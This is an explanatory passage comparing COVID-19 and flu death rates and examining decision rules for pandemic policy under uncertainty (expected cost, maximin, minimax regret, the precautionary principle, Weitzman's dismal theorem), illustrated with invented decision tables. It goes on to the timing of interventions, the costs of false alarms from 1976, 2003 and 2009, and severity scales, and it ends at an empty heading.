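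Hospital studies can be less reassuring. *COVID-19 Versus Influenza Hospitalizations in Late 2025 in Poland* examined 314 adults admitted between September and December 2025 and found that the COVID-19 patients died about twice as often as the flu patients. They were also older and more likely to have cancer, which could explain part of the gap. *Short- and long-term outcomes following COVID-19 or Influenza hospitalization in adults* matched patients to reduce such differences and followed them for a year. Among those aged 75 and over, 42 percent of the COVID-19 patients died, compared with 22 percent of the flu patients. The difference was not significant among those aged 19 to 40.

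Matching can also remove the difference that researchers want to measure. *Clinical outcomes and characteristics of critically ill patients* compared 84 COVID-19 patients with 42 flu patients, all of them on ventilators and matched for the severity of their lung failure. More of the flu patients died (26 percent against 11 percent), but the type of virus had no effect once the researchers accounted for how ill each patient was. Because everyone in the study was already on a ventilator, it can't show which virus is more likely to make someone need one.

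Age complicates the comparison even in very large studies. *Outcomes of COVID-19 in the Omicron-predominant wave* covers more than 25 million diagnoses in Japan between May 2022 and April 2023, when the milder Omicron variant was dominant. The table gives the share of patients in selected age groups who died of any cause within 60 days. The ratio in the last column is adjusted for sex and other illnesses, and a value above 1 means COVID-19 was deadlier.

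| Age | COVID-19 | Flu | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 0.004% | 0.018% | 0.21 |
| 30–39 | 0.008% | 0.015% | 0.54 |
| 40–49 | 0.021% | 0.014% | 1.37 |
| 60–69 | 0.27% | 0.11% | 2.05 |
| 80 and over | 5.49% | 3.76% | 1.41 |

Flu was deadlier for people under 40, and COVID-19 was deadlier for everyone older. The unadjusted death rate across all ages was about 7.5 times as high for COVID-19 patients as for flu patients, even though the ratio was below 2.5 in every age group. The combined ratio is so high because 63 percent of the flu patients were under 20, compared with 27 percent of the COVID-19 patients.

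Total deaths differed even more. About 91,000 people died within 60 days of a COVID-19 diagnosis and about 2,500 within 60 days of a flu diagnosis, partly because COVID-19 had five times as many diagnosed cases. So although the two diseases carried a similar risk of death that year for a Japanese patient in their forties, COVID-19 was by far the larger problem for the country's health system.

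## Choosing a policy when the probabilities are unknown

Governments have to act on a new pathogen long before anyone can compare it fairly with flu. On 24 April 2020, the data could still barely narrow down how common or how deadly COVID-19 was in New York. *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2020) reports ranges based on a few weak assumptions, such as that untested people were less likely to be infected than tested ones. Under these assumptions, between 1.7 and 61.8 percent of the state's people had caught the virus, and it had killed between 0.1 and 4.9 percent of those infected.

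Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, has several rules for cases where the probabilities are unknown. Two planners who agree on every fact can still choose different policies if they use different rules.

### One table and the expected-cost rule

Suppose a new pathogen could be mild, serious or catastrophic. A government can do nothing, act early or impose a prolonged closure. Early action, such as quarantining travellers and limiting large gatherings, costs 1 unit and prevents 90 percent of the losses. The closure costs 30 units and prevents 95 percent. The table gives the total loss in each case, using invented figures.

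| Policy | Mild | Serious | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0.1 | 5 | 200 |
| Early action | 1.01 | 1.5 | 21 |
| Prolonged closure | 30.005 | 30.25 | 40 |

Manski advises planners to start by discarding any policy that is dominated, meaning that another policy is at least as good in every case and better in some. Early action beats the closure in all three columns, so planners can discard the closure without knowing any probabilities. The closure costs 29 units more than early action and prevents only another 5 percent of the losses, so it would be better only if the pathogen's losses exceeded 580 units. It could also be worth considering if the chance to act early had passed.

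To choose between the other two policies by expected cost, the planner needs probabilities. With a pessimistic set of 90 percent for mild, 9 percent for serious and 1 percent for catastrophic, the expected cost of doing nothing is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.01 × 200 = 2.54.

Early action has an expected cost of 1.25, so it is the better choice. With optimistic probabilities of 99, 0.9 and 0.1 percent, the expected cost is 0.34 for doing nothing and 1.03 for early action, so doing nothing is better.

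Early action costs 1 unit and prevents 90 percent of the expected loss, so it is worthwhile whenever the expected loss without it is above 1.11 units. If a serious pathogen stays nine times as likely as a catastrophic one, early action becomes worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe rises above about 1 in 240. In the first weeks of an outbreak, no one can reliably tell a chance of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 1,000.

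Gelman (2020), in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, agrees with Taleb that single-number forecasts are nearly useless, but adds that forecasting a whole distribution is very hard. The expected-cost rule requires the whole distribution, and in this example the 1 percent chance of catastrophe accounts for 2 of the 2.54 units of expected cost.

### Rules that use no probabilities

A planner who wants to avoid using probabilities can compare the policies by their worst outcomes alone. The worst losses are 200 with no action, 21 with early action and 40 with the closure, so the planner acts early. Economists call this rule maximin because they usually describe it as maximizing the minimum welfare.

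The rule gives the same answer whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10 or 1 in a trillion, but that answer depends on how bad the planner assumes the worst case to be. If a catastrophic pathogen would cost 1,000 units instead of 200, the total would be 101 with early action and 80 with the closure, so the planner would choose the closure.

Manski mostly uses a different rule, minimax regret. A policy's regret in a given case is its loss minus the smallest loss that any available policy would have led to in that case. The planner finds each policy's greatest regret across the possible cases and chooses the policy whose greatest regret is smallest.

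| Policy | Regret if mild | Regret if serious | Regret if catastrophic | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 3.5 | 179 | 179 |
| Early action | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Prolonged closure | 29.9 | 28.75 | 19 | 29.9 |

Early action is again best, but the two rules don't always lead to the same choice. Suppose it is too late to act early and a catastrophic pathogen would cause a loss of 50 units if nothing were done. The worst loss is 32.5 under the closure and 50 if the planner does nothing, so a maximin planner chooses the closure. But the closure's greatest regret is 29.9, when the pathogen proves mild, while the greatest regret from doing nothing is 17.5, so a minimax-regret planner does nothing.

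Manski also suggests giving different regions different policies, much as an investor holds several kinds of shares. In the last example, closing 37 percent of the regions would reduce the greatest regret from 17.5 to 11. The government would also learn how well each policy works by comparing the regions. This approach is less suited to a contagious disease than to most policy problems, because an outbreak in an open region can spread to a closed one.

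Van den End and Ben-Haim (2021), in *Robust Policy in Times of Pandemic*, prefer "robust satisficing". A planner first makes a value judgement about what result would be acceptable, then chooses the policy that would still achieve it if the estimates were badly wrong. Suppose the government can tolerate a total loss of 50 units. Early action stays within that limit as long as the pathogen would cause losses of no more than 490 if nothing were done. The closure stays within it up to 400, and doing nothing up to 50. If the government can tolerate 100 units, the closure is the most robust because it works up to 1,400, compared with 990 for early action.

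### Weighing several models

Planners often have several models that give different probabilities. *Decision-making under model misspecification* (Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues, 2026) divides the uncertainty into three layers. Risk is uncertainty within a model, as in a game of chance. Model ambiguity is uncertainty about which of the available models is right. Misspecification is the possibility that none of them is right. In 2021, Loïc Berger, a member of this team, and other colleagues had recommended the same approach for pandemics and suggested that governments include a decision analyst among their advisers.

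A planner can treat the pessimistic and optimistic probabilities as two models. The table shows how the choice between doing nothing and acting early depends on the way the planner combines them. In each row, the policy with the lower cost is better.

| Method | No action | Early action |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic model only | 0.34 | 1.03 |
| Average, with a 20 percent weight on the pessimistic model | 0.78 | 1.08 |
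| Same weights, with aversion to ambiguity | 1.18 | 1.08 |
| Whichever model is worse for each policy | 2.54 | 1.25 |
| Optimistic model, with fear of misspecification | 2.75 | 1.04 |

In a plain average, doubt about the models counts like any other risk. With this average, early action is the better choice when the pessimistic model's weight is at least 35 percent.

A planner who is averse to ambiguity gives extra importance to models that predict high costs. In the third row, the planner squares each model's expected cost, averages the squares and takes the square root. This favours early action even though the pessimistic model still has a weight of only 20 percent. In the fourth row, the planner is even more cautious, ignoring the weights and judging each policy by its most pessimistic model.

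The last row allows for the possibility that the optimistic model is itself wrong. The planner considers every possible set of probabilities p, including sets that no scientific model supports, and looks for the one that makes this quantity largest:

expected cost under p − (1/λ) × distance of p from the model.

The distance is relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and λ measures the planner's fear that the model is wrong. With λ = 0.02, the planner evaluates doing nothing as if the chance of catastrophe were about 5 percent instead of 0.1 percent. The expected cost is then 10.5 units, from which the planner subtracts 7.7 for departing so far from the model.

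Ghirri and colleagues describe λ as a matter of taste, so epidemiological data can't determine it. Planners have to choose how cautious to be, and can then use the method to apply that caution consistently. When Ghirri and colleagues applied the method to climate policy, greater fear of misspecification led to stricter limits on emissions.

*Hayek on complexity, uncertainty and pandemic response* raises a more basic objection, that governments may be unable to make such calculations. Much of the information doesn't exist in any one place, and the links between a measure and its effects are unclear, so policy rests largely on guesswork by a few powerful bodies. This objection applies to every rule above, since even the worst-loss rule requires an estimate of how well each measure works. But doing nothing also relies on a guess about what will happen, so the objection is a better reason to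 choose measures that are easy to reverse than it is to avoid acting.

### The precautionary argument

By 26 January 2020, China had restricted the travel of tens of millions of people and the virus had reached many other countries. That day, Norman and colleagues argued that governments should set aside cost-benefit analysis and limit travel immediately, even though nobody knew how contagious or deadly the virus was.

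Their argument relies on *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, a 2014 paper by Taleb and others. Its central idea is ruin, an irrecoverable loss. A gambler who loses everything can't keep playing, however good the later odds. If each exposure carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, the chance of surviving n exposures is (1 − 1/10,000)^n, which is 37 percent after 10,000 exposures and less than 0.005 percent after 100,000. So a risk that looks acceptable once will almost certainly lead to ruin if people keep taking it.

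Taleb and colleagues then argue that an irreversible harm to humanity is infinite because it lasts forever. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite harm, gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. People who want to take such a risk should have to show that it is safe, and uncertainty about the danger is a reason for more caution. Taleb and colleagues compare such caution with leaving a plane before take-off if you doubt the pilot's skill.

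The principle applies only to harms that can spread through a whole system and have fat tails. The paper applies it to genetically modified crops, for example, but not to small-scale nuclear power, because a nuclear accident would do mostly local damage. It warns that treating a local harm as ruin usually does more harm than good, like dangerous surgery to remove a benign growth.

Norman and colleagues applied the principle to pandemics because infections multiply and modern travel connects the whole world. They favoured reducing travel because it would help even if the early estimates were wrong. Temperature checks at airports, by contrast, would fail if people without symptoms could spread the virus. They also expected rapid growth to overwhelm contact tracing.

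The warning about repeated risks is correct if the chance of ruin stays the same or rises. If that chance falls quickly enough, ruin never becomes certain. For example, a risk of 0.1 percent this century that halves each century afterward adds up to about 0.2 percent over all time. Norman and colleagues think faster travel is making the risk rise.

COVID-19 also probably did not threaten ruin in this strict sense. Even the highest IFR compatible with Manski's figures for New York, 4.9 percent, would have left the great majority of people alive. Nobody had established such an upper limit in January, so the argument was stronger then than in April. It is strongest for a pathogen whose fatality rate could still be very high.

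If any chance of ruin makes a policy's expected loss infinite, the planner can't use expected loss to rank policies, because every policy carries some such chance. Even a long closure might, with some tiny probability, lead to an irreversible disaster such as a nuclear war. The planner could instead choose the policy with the lowest chance of ruin, but that requires the kind of probability estimate that the argument was meant to avoid. This rule would also justify any sacrifice for a slightly smaller chance of ruin.

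*The Precautionary Principle* partly anticipates this problem by warning that preventive measures can create new risks for the whole system. It recommends removing the source of a danger, or putting up barriers that stop harm from spreading, over more elaborate interventions. Travel quarantines fit this advice much better than a prolonged closure. In their later article, Taleb and colleagues describe lockdowns as a consequence of failing to quarantine travellers early. They accept that lockdowns can help briefly at the start of an outbreak, but say that such measures can do lasting damage and restrict freedom too much. Their position is therefore closer to the early-action row of the table than to the closure row.

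### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman (2009) reached a similar conclusion about cost-benefit analysis in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, without first assuming that ruin has an infinite cost. Taleb and colleagues cite his result, which he called the dismal theorem, as a reason not to weigh costs against benefits when a risk threatens humanity's survival.

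The theorem concerns how much people today should give up to protect people in the future. In simplified form, the argument has five steps:

1. Let C be future consumption as a share of today's. An extra unit is worth more to people who have little. A common assumption sets its value at C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much if consumption halves, and 10,000 times as much if it falls by 99 percent.
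2. The amount that people today should pay to guarantee one more unit in the future is the average of C^(−η) over all possible futures, adjusted for the time they have to wait.
3. If the logarithm of C follows a normal distribution with a known mean and standard deviation, this average is finite. Terrible futures become less probable faster than the value of an extra unit rises.
4. In reality, nobody knows the standard deviation. People estimate it from a limited number of observations, and it may be larger than they think. Averaging over all its possible values replaces the normal distribution with a Student-t distribution, whose tail falls as a power law.
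5. The probability of terrible futures now falls too slowly to offset the rising value of consumption, so the average is infinite. This holds for any finite number of observations.

Suppose the logarithm of C has a distribution with a tail exponent of 3. On a logarithmic scale, a 99.9 percent fall in consumption is 1.5 times as large as a 99 percent fall, so a fall at least that large is about 3.4 times less likely. But an extra unit of consumption is worth 100 times as much after the larger fall, so each further step into the tail adds more to the average than the previous one.

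Weitzman makes the average finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which civilization ends, rather than concluding that society should give up everything it has. The minimum depends on how much people would pay to reduce the risk of civilization ending. With η = 2, valuing survival at 100 times yearly consumption puts the minimum at about 1 percent of today's level, and valuing it at 1,000 times puts it at about 0.1 percent. The average still depends heavily on the value placed on survival, which nobody knows how to choose.

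The economist William Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, developed the objection with the example of an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, they should pay to deflect it however small its chance of hitting the Earth, even 10^(−1,000,000). Societies accept tiny risks of disaster when prevention is ruinously expensive, so Nordhaus treats extinction as extremely but not infinitely bad.

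The tail must also be fat enough. In a simplified version of the theorem, Nordhaus assumes that consumption itself, rather than its logarithm, has a power-law tail near zero. With a tail exponent of 3, the expected loss of welfare is infinite only if η is at least 4, which is more aversion to risk than economists normally observe. He estimated the exponent from falls in output per person across 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, and found values between about 2.3 and 4.5. These tails are too thin to produce an infinite expected loss with η = 2. But a national collapse is a limited guide to a global one, because a country in trouble can still trade with others and receive their help.

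Nordhaus also points out that the theorem contains no policies. If people can't stop the very worst asteroids, those asteroids shouldn't affect how much they spend on stopping smaller ones. If the expected loss in the decision table were infinite, early action would leave 10 percent of it and a closure would leave 5 percent. Both amounts are still infinite, so an infinite expected loss is not in itself a reason to choose either policy.

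A firm limit on losses rules out an infinite expected cost. Nordhaus uses Antarctic ice cores to suggest a limit of about 12°C on the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman had already replied in his original article that a limit removes the infinity, but that the answer can remain very large and depend on exactly where the limit lies. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to these basic ideas than to the technical details.

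Nordhaus's distinction between strong and weak tail dominance helps separate their positions. Under strong dominance, the best policy keeps changing as planners consider ever rarer events. Under weak dominance, it eventually settles, but rare events still affect it greatly. Pandemics fit weak dominance better, provided extinction counts as a finite loss, because deaths can't exceed the world's population. When Glennerster and colleagues removed every limit short of extinction, for example, their estimate of yearly pandemic losses roughly doubled.

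Weak dominance can still change a decision. With the optimistic probabilities, doing nothing was the better choice. Suppose the planner also allows for losses of 2,000 and 20,000 units, each one-fifth as likely as the loss before it, as a power law with α = 0.7 would imply. These two losses have a combined chance of only about 1 in 4,000, but including them raises the expected loss without action from 0.34 to 1.54 units. The expected cost of early action rises only from 1.03 to 1.15, so early action becomes the better choice.

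### Whose worst case?

Replying to Taleb and colleagues, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner argue that there is no single worst case to prepare for, because closures can also cause extreme harm. Ioannidis had already warned in his March 2020 essay that long lockdowns might lead to financial crisis, civil strife and even war.

Anyone can reverse the recommendation of either maximin or minimax regret by imagining a sufficiently terrible side effect. Suppose the planner adds a fourth case to the decision table, in which the pathogen is mild but either early action or a closure would set off a disaster that adds 300 units of loss. The worst loss rises to 301 with early action and 330 with the closure, both above the 200 from doing nothing, so a maximin planner now does nothing. A minimax-regret planner also does nothing.

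Expected cost is less vulnerable to this objection because it accounts for the side effect's probability. With the pessimistic probabilities, early action is still better unless it has more than about a 0.4 percent chance of causing the disaster. A chance that high seems unlikely for a few weeks of travel quarantine, but more plausible for a closure lasting many months. The objection is therefore much stronger against prolonged closures than against the early measures that Taleb and colleagues prefer.

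Taleb and colleagues also argue that critics blame the response for harm that the disease would have caused anyway. People afraid of infection stop going out, and a 15 percent fall in revenue can close a New York restaurant permanently. A fair comparison would add these losses to the no-action row and count only the additional damage under early action and closure. How much this changes the comparison depends on how cautious people would have been without any orders.

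Taleb and colleagues want governments to prepare for pandemics the way the Dutch prepare for floods. They note that the Dutch design their dykes for extreme sea levels, including levels higher than any on record, and not for the average. Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner reject the comparison.

The comparison with dykes is right that planning for the average is not enough, since a dyke built for the average sea level would fail in the first storm. But a dyke has a known cost and rarely causes a disaster of its own, whereas a closure disrupts the society it is meant to protect. Stockpiles of masks and spare hospital beds are much more like dykes, while a prolonged closure is more like evacuating the coast for months because a storm might come. Even dyke builders must decide which floods would be too expensive to stop, so preparing for extremes still involves weighing expense and harm against benefits.

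A worst case is also easy to mistake for a forecast. Gelman describes how the columnist John Fund accused the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson of repeatedly overestimating deaths in earlier outbreaks. Fund had used the upper ends of Ferguson's ranges, which should usually be higher than the actual death toll. Preparing for an upper limit that is never reached isn't necessarily a mistake, just as buying fire insurance isn't a waste if the house never burns.

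Sunstein has long criticized the precautionary principle because precautions carry risks too. In later work, including the book *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), he gives the worst-case rule a limited role. He thinks it is usually a poor rule for regulators, but it can make sense when the worst outcome is extremely bad, officials can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, and removing the danger would not impose very high costs or sacrifice very large benefits.

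Early action in the table meets Sunstein's conditions, because it costs 1 unit and removes 180 units of catastrophic loss. The closure doesn't meet them as long as early action is still possible. If it is too late for early action, the closure costs 30 units and removes 190, and it is unclear whether it meets the conditions. Which costs count as "very high" is a matter of judgement, so two officials could accept Sunstein's test and still disagree about a closure.

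### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of these disputes are about facts, such as how deadly a pathogen could be, how far travel limits reduce its spread, and how many people die because a closure delays their medical treatment. The evidence may arrive too late to settle them during an outbreak. Manski criticizes the Imperial College report of March 2020 for recommending strict suppression of the virus without estimating the economic and social harm. Better research could have provided part of that estimate.

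Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Taleb and colleagues reject trading the lives of older people for economic gains because they think each generation owes protection to the one before it, whereas a cost-benefit analyst puts a price on every death. People also disagree about how much worse extinction would be than a disaster that kills nearly everyone, since only extinction prevents all future generations from existing. In *COVID-19, uncertainty, and moral experiments*, Klenk and Van de Poel (2021) argue that governments faced moral as well as factual uncertainty, because values such as life and freedom have no common scale. They recommend trying policies and learning from the results, including which outcomes people find acceptable.

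The choice of a decision rule depends partly on whether anyone can estimate the probabilities, which is largely a factual question. It also depends on how much extra caution to apply when nobody can, which is a value judgement. Ghirri and colleagues represent this degree of caution with λ.

This choice affects how much evidence a government needs before it acts. With the pessimistic probabilities, early action must prevent at least 39 percent of the losses to justify its cost of 1 unit. With the optimistic ones, it could not justify that cost even if it prevented every loss. A planner who compares only the worst losses from acting early and from doing nothing would accept early action if it prevented just over 0.5 percent of the losses. Someone who doubts that travel quarantines work well could therefore reject them on expected cost but still support them as protection against the worst case.

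## When to act, and what false alarms cost

Early action did well under most of the decision rules in the last section, but a government that acts early knows very little about the pathogen. If it waits a few weeks, it will know much more about the fatality rate, but it may face a much larger epidemic.

### Three weeks of waiting

Suppose a city has 100 new infections a day and the number doubles every four days. A study that will show whether the disease is mild or serious takes three weeks. In that time the daily number doubles 5.25 times, so the city will have about 3,800 new infections a day when the results arrive.

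Suppose also that restrictions halve new infections every 14 days, and that the disease is either serious, killing 0.5 percent of the people it infects, or mild, killing nobody. The city keeps any restrictions until new infections fall to 10 a day or the study shows that the disease is mild.

| Policy | If the disease is mild | If the disease is serious |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | 21 days of restrictions | 47 days of restrictions, 13 deaths |
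| Wait for the study | No restrictions | 120 days of restrictions, 494 deaths |

If the disease is serious, waiting 21 days adds about 74 days of restrictions, because each day of growth takes three and a half days to undo. If p is the chance that the disease is serious, the expected number of days under restrictions is 21(1 − p) + 46.5p for a city that acts now and 120p for one that waits. The two are equal when p is 22 percent. Above that, acting now leads to fewer days of restrictions on average. Counting deaths lowers the threshold to just under 4 percent if the city considers one death as bad as one day of restrictions.

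Waiting does much less harm when an outbreak grows slowly. With a doubling time of 16 days, infections grow only 2.5-fold during the study, and the threshold based on days of restrictions rises from 22 to 53 percent.

The example assumes that restrictions work and that the city will eventually impose them if the disease is serious. It also assumes that the study takes equally long whether or not the city acts early, but restrictions leave researchers with fewer infections to study, so acting early can slow the research a little.

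### What a week was worth in 2020

In *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman (2020) estimated how many deaths the country could have prevented by acting earlier. They built a model of transmission within and between counties, using data on people's movements, and fitted it to reported infections and deaths from 15 March to 3 May. They then reran the model with the same fall in transmission starting earlier. In the version of the paper they posted that May, starting one week earlier prevented about 36,000 deaths, or 55 percent of the total, and starting two weeks earlier prevented about 54,000, or 83 percent.

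These results are close to what simple arithmetic gives for an epidemic that doubles every five or six days. It is harder to know whether a government could have made transmission fall sooner. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that the public might have complied less in early March, when few people knew anyone who was ill.

Many people also changed their behaviour without orders. Goolsbee and Syverson (2021), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, used phone location data to compare visits to businesses on either side of boundaries between places with different rules. Visits fell by 60 percent, but legal restrictions accounted for only 7 percentage points of that. An order issued a week earlier might therefore have achieved much less than it did in the model, unless it also persuaded people that the danger was real.

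Another criticism is that estimates from models of this type depend heavily on the choice of model. Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues (2021), in *Effect estimates of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions are non-robust and highly model-dependent*, compared two Imperial College models of the European epidemics. In one, lockdowns accounted for most of the fall in transmission, while in the other they had little or no effect, because transmission had usually fallen a great deal before they began. This is a strong reason to doubt estimates of what each measure achieved, but a weaker objection to the claim that the same fall in transmission would have saved many more lives if it had come earlier.

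The UK's official COVID-19 inquiry reached a similar conclusion in November 2025. It cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths, or 48 percent of the total in England's first wave. It also found that the country might have avoided a lockdown if the government had introduced milder measures sooner. Nobody can test that claim directly, but it fits the worked example, in which acting early greatly reduces the time spent under restrictions.

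### The dispute over waiting for evidence

Taleb and colleagues use the term "delay fallacy" for the argument that decisions should wait because more information is coming. Extra data from the ordinary part of a fat-tailed distribution are little help in estimating its extremes, and by the time an extreme event provides the evidence, it is often too late to stop it. They want governments to act while a threat is small and cheap to stop. They limit this argument, like their precautionary principle, to risks that multiply through a whole system, because people can also make frivolous claims about danger.

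In his March 2020 essay, Ioannidis accepted that short periods of extreme social distancing "may be bearable", although the essay is often read as a call to wait. He mainly asked how long such measures should last if nobody checked whether they were needed or worked. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch replied in STAT the next day that enough was already known to justify acting, and that governments should collect better data at the same time.

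Taleb's group and Ioannidis's group both accept strict measures for a short time at the start, and both think long lockdowns do serious harm. They disagree most about what to do if the data are still poor after the first few weeks. Taleb's group thinks continuing uncertainty is a reason to remain cautious, while Ioannidis's group thinks a government should have to justify each extension of the measures with new evidence.

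A measure with a fixed end date would give both sides much of what they want. In the worked example, the city that acts first imposes restrictions for 21 days while the study runs, then decides again. If the study were inconclusive, the disagreement would return, and a government would have to decide whether doubt was a reason to extend the restrictions or to lift them.

### The alarms of 1976, 2003 and 2009

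In early 1976, a swine flu virus infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, so President Gerald Ford announced a plan in March to vaccinate every American. Vaccination began in October and reached about 45 million people before officials stopped it in December. By then it was clear that the vaccine could cause Guillain–Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can paralyse the patient. The virus never spread beyond the base, but the vaccine caused roughly one extra case of the syndrome for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 in all.

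*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) mainly criticizes officials for deciding in March both to make the vaccine and to give it to everyone, without specifying what evidence would change the plan. It doesn't blame them for taking the threat seriously. Making the vaccine in the spring was a sensible precaution, because manufacturers needed months. Injecting it was a separate decision, and by October the virus had been absent for most of a year.

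Officials had an argument against storing the vaccine, because a stockpile would have protected fewer people if the virus had returned suddenly. Flu can cross a country in weeks, and people need time to develop immunity after vaccination. But officials could still have vaccinated the people at highest risk first, and expanded the programme if the virus reappeared.

SARS in 2003 was a real threat that health authorities contained. WHO issued a global alert in March, and by July hospitals and health departments had stopped the spread by isolating patients and quarantining their contacts. This worked because most patients became highly infectious only after they were visibly ill. Toronto relaxed its hospital precautions in May, when the outbreak seemed to be over, and a second wave began among patients nobody had recognized as infected.

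Jong-Wha Lee and Warwick McKibbin estimated the economic cost of SARS at about $40 billion. SARS killed 774 people, so that is about $50 million per death. This looks like a terrible overreaction if one assumes the disease would have stopped on its own. Much of the cost came from people avoiding travel and restaurants out of fear, rather than from the measures that contained the virus.

The 2009 pandemic comes closest to a false alarm. WHO declared it in June under rules that required a new virus to spread widely but set no minimum severity. In July, the UK government published a range of 3,100 to 65,000 deaths, which Ioannidis and colleagues later cited as a failed forecast. The upper figure assumed that 30 percent of the population would fall ill and 0.35 percent of those people would die. The lower figure matches 5 percent falling ill and 0.1 percent of them dying. Officials presented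 the death figures as planning assumptions, and they lowered the worst case to 19,000 in September and 1,000 in October.

The recorded death toll was 457. The figure of 65,000 was a worst case, so it was not necessarily a mistake, but the lower figure of 3,100 was almost seven times the recorded toll, which shows that the range was too narrow. People who heard only the two figures had reason to think that at least 3,100 deaths were certain.

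Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the British response for the government in 2010, judged it proportionate at a cost of about £1.2 billion. She criticized the contract with one vaccine manufacturer because it didn't let the government cancel doses it no longer needed. One vaccine used in Europe, Pandemrix, also caused narcolepsy, a chronic sleep disorder. In England, it affected about one in 55,000 children who received a dose.

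### Judging a precaution after a mild outcome

Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and prevents 50 units of loss if a severe pandemic follows. It is worthwhile whenever the chance of a severe pandemic is above 1 in 50. If the chance is just above that, about 49 in 50 alarms will be false, but a government that responds to all of them will still have chosen well. A single mild outcome is therefore weak evidence about whether a precaution was justified.

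A mild outcome can also result from the precaution. Taleb and colleagues cite Anthony Fauci, a senior US health official, who warned in June 2020 that infections could reach 100,000 a day. They argue that critics should not have treated the warning as a forecast to check later, because it was meant to get people to act. They also mock anyone who boards up their windows before a hurricane and then complains that the damage was small.

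People can use these arguments to excuse almost any alarm, even a careless one. Forecasters can guard against this by publishing probabilities and letting others check them over many outbreaks. If they repeatedly give a 10 percent chance of a severe pandemic, roughly one such warning in ten should come true. Severe pandemics are too rare for a quick check, but officials can test the same forecasters on more common events, such as whether a new outbreak will pass 1,000 cases.

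Critics can also compare places that acted differently, or ask whether a less drastic measure would have given the same protection. The 1976 programme looks worse by the second test than by its small number of victims, because storing the vaccine would have avoided the injuries and kept much of the benefit.

False alarms also do harm if they lead people to ignore later warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where more of the recent warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent. Pandemic warnings are far less frequent than tornado warnings, so the effect may differ in size, but there is no obvious reason it would be absent.

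A false alarm can also reduce later spending on preparedness. In 2009, France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine, but fewer than one person in ten took it, and the health minister faced years of criticism for waste. The state's stock of surgical masks fell from about a billion in 2009 to 117 million at the start of 2020. Expired masks and a change in who was responsible for buying them explain part of the fall, but spending to prepare for another pandemic had also become hard to defend. The US national stockpile gave out about 85 million N95 respirators in 2009 and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived.

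A planner should therefore count some loss of future trust and funding among the harms of each alarm. This loss is probably smaller for a measure that affects a few hundred travellers than for one that closes every school in the country.

### Measures for an unknown fatality rate

The early measures in the last section's example were quarantines for travellers and limits on large gatherings. These cost little, and governments can drop them within days if the pathogen proves mild. Schools can also reopen quickly, but missed lessons are hard to make up, so school closures need stronger evidence or an earlier review date.

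Research on severity should start at the same time. Hospitals can report patients from the first week, but they miss mild infections. Researchers can find those by testing everyone in the households of early cases, or by testing a random sample of the population for antibodies.

Early studies can mislead when few people have been infected. In April 2020, Eran Bendavid, Ioannidis and other researchers tested 3,330 people in Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the coronavirus. Fifty of them, or 1.5 percent, tested positive. But when the team checked the test on 401 samples that should all have been negative, two came back positive. That result was compatible with a false-positive rate of up to nearly 2 percent, so false positives alone could have produced all 50. Gelman and other statisticians objected that the first version of the study claimed far too much certainty. The study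 was still quick and cheap, and larger surveys with better-checked tests soon gave more useful estimates.

Vaccines take the longest to prepare. Before the outbreak, factories must be built, staff trained, and vaccines against related viruses tested. A government can pay for doses before deciding whether to use them, as was also possible in 1976.

### Severity scales

Officials need a common way to describe severity as evidence arrives. In 2007, CDC introduced an index with five categories, based entirely on the case fatality rate. Category 1 covered rates below 0.1 percent, and Category 5 covered rates of 2 percent or more. Such an index would be unreliable if it used early case fatality rates. WHO's figure of 3.4 percent in March 2020 would have put COVID-19 in Category 5. Researchers later estimated median infection fatality rates of 0.31 to 0.47 percent, which would have put it in Category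 2.

CDC later replaced the index with the Pandemic Severity Assessment Framework, which Reed, Biggerstaff and colleagues (2013) set out in *Novel Framework for Assessing Epidemiologic Effects of Influenza Epidemics and Pandemics*. The framework scores transmissibility from 1 to 5 and clinical severity from 1 to 7, using several measures for each, such as the attack rate in schools and the ratio of deaths to hospitalizations. In the first weeks, officials judge only whether each is low to moderate or moderate to high, and they assign the finer scores when they have better data. Separate scores are useful because a mild disease that infects most of a country can kill more people than a deadly one that barely spreads.

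WHO's 2017 Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment uses three indicators: how easily the virus spreads, how seriously ill it makes people, and how much strain it puts on health care and society. Countries rate each one from below the seasonal threshold up to "extraordinary" by comparing it with their own past flu seasons. This works well in countries with good records, but many lack them, and a disease other than flu may have no past seasons to compare with.

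Both scales describe an outbreak after it has begun to spread among people. For animal flu viruses that are not yet spreading among people, CDC has a separate tool, in which experts score ten traits of the virus, its hosts and people's immunity. Officials use the scores to help decide which viruses need a vaccine first, but CDC does not present them as probabilities of a pandemic.

### H5N1 bird flu

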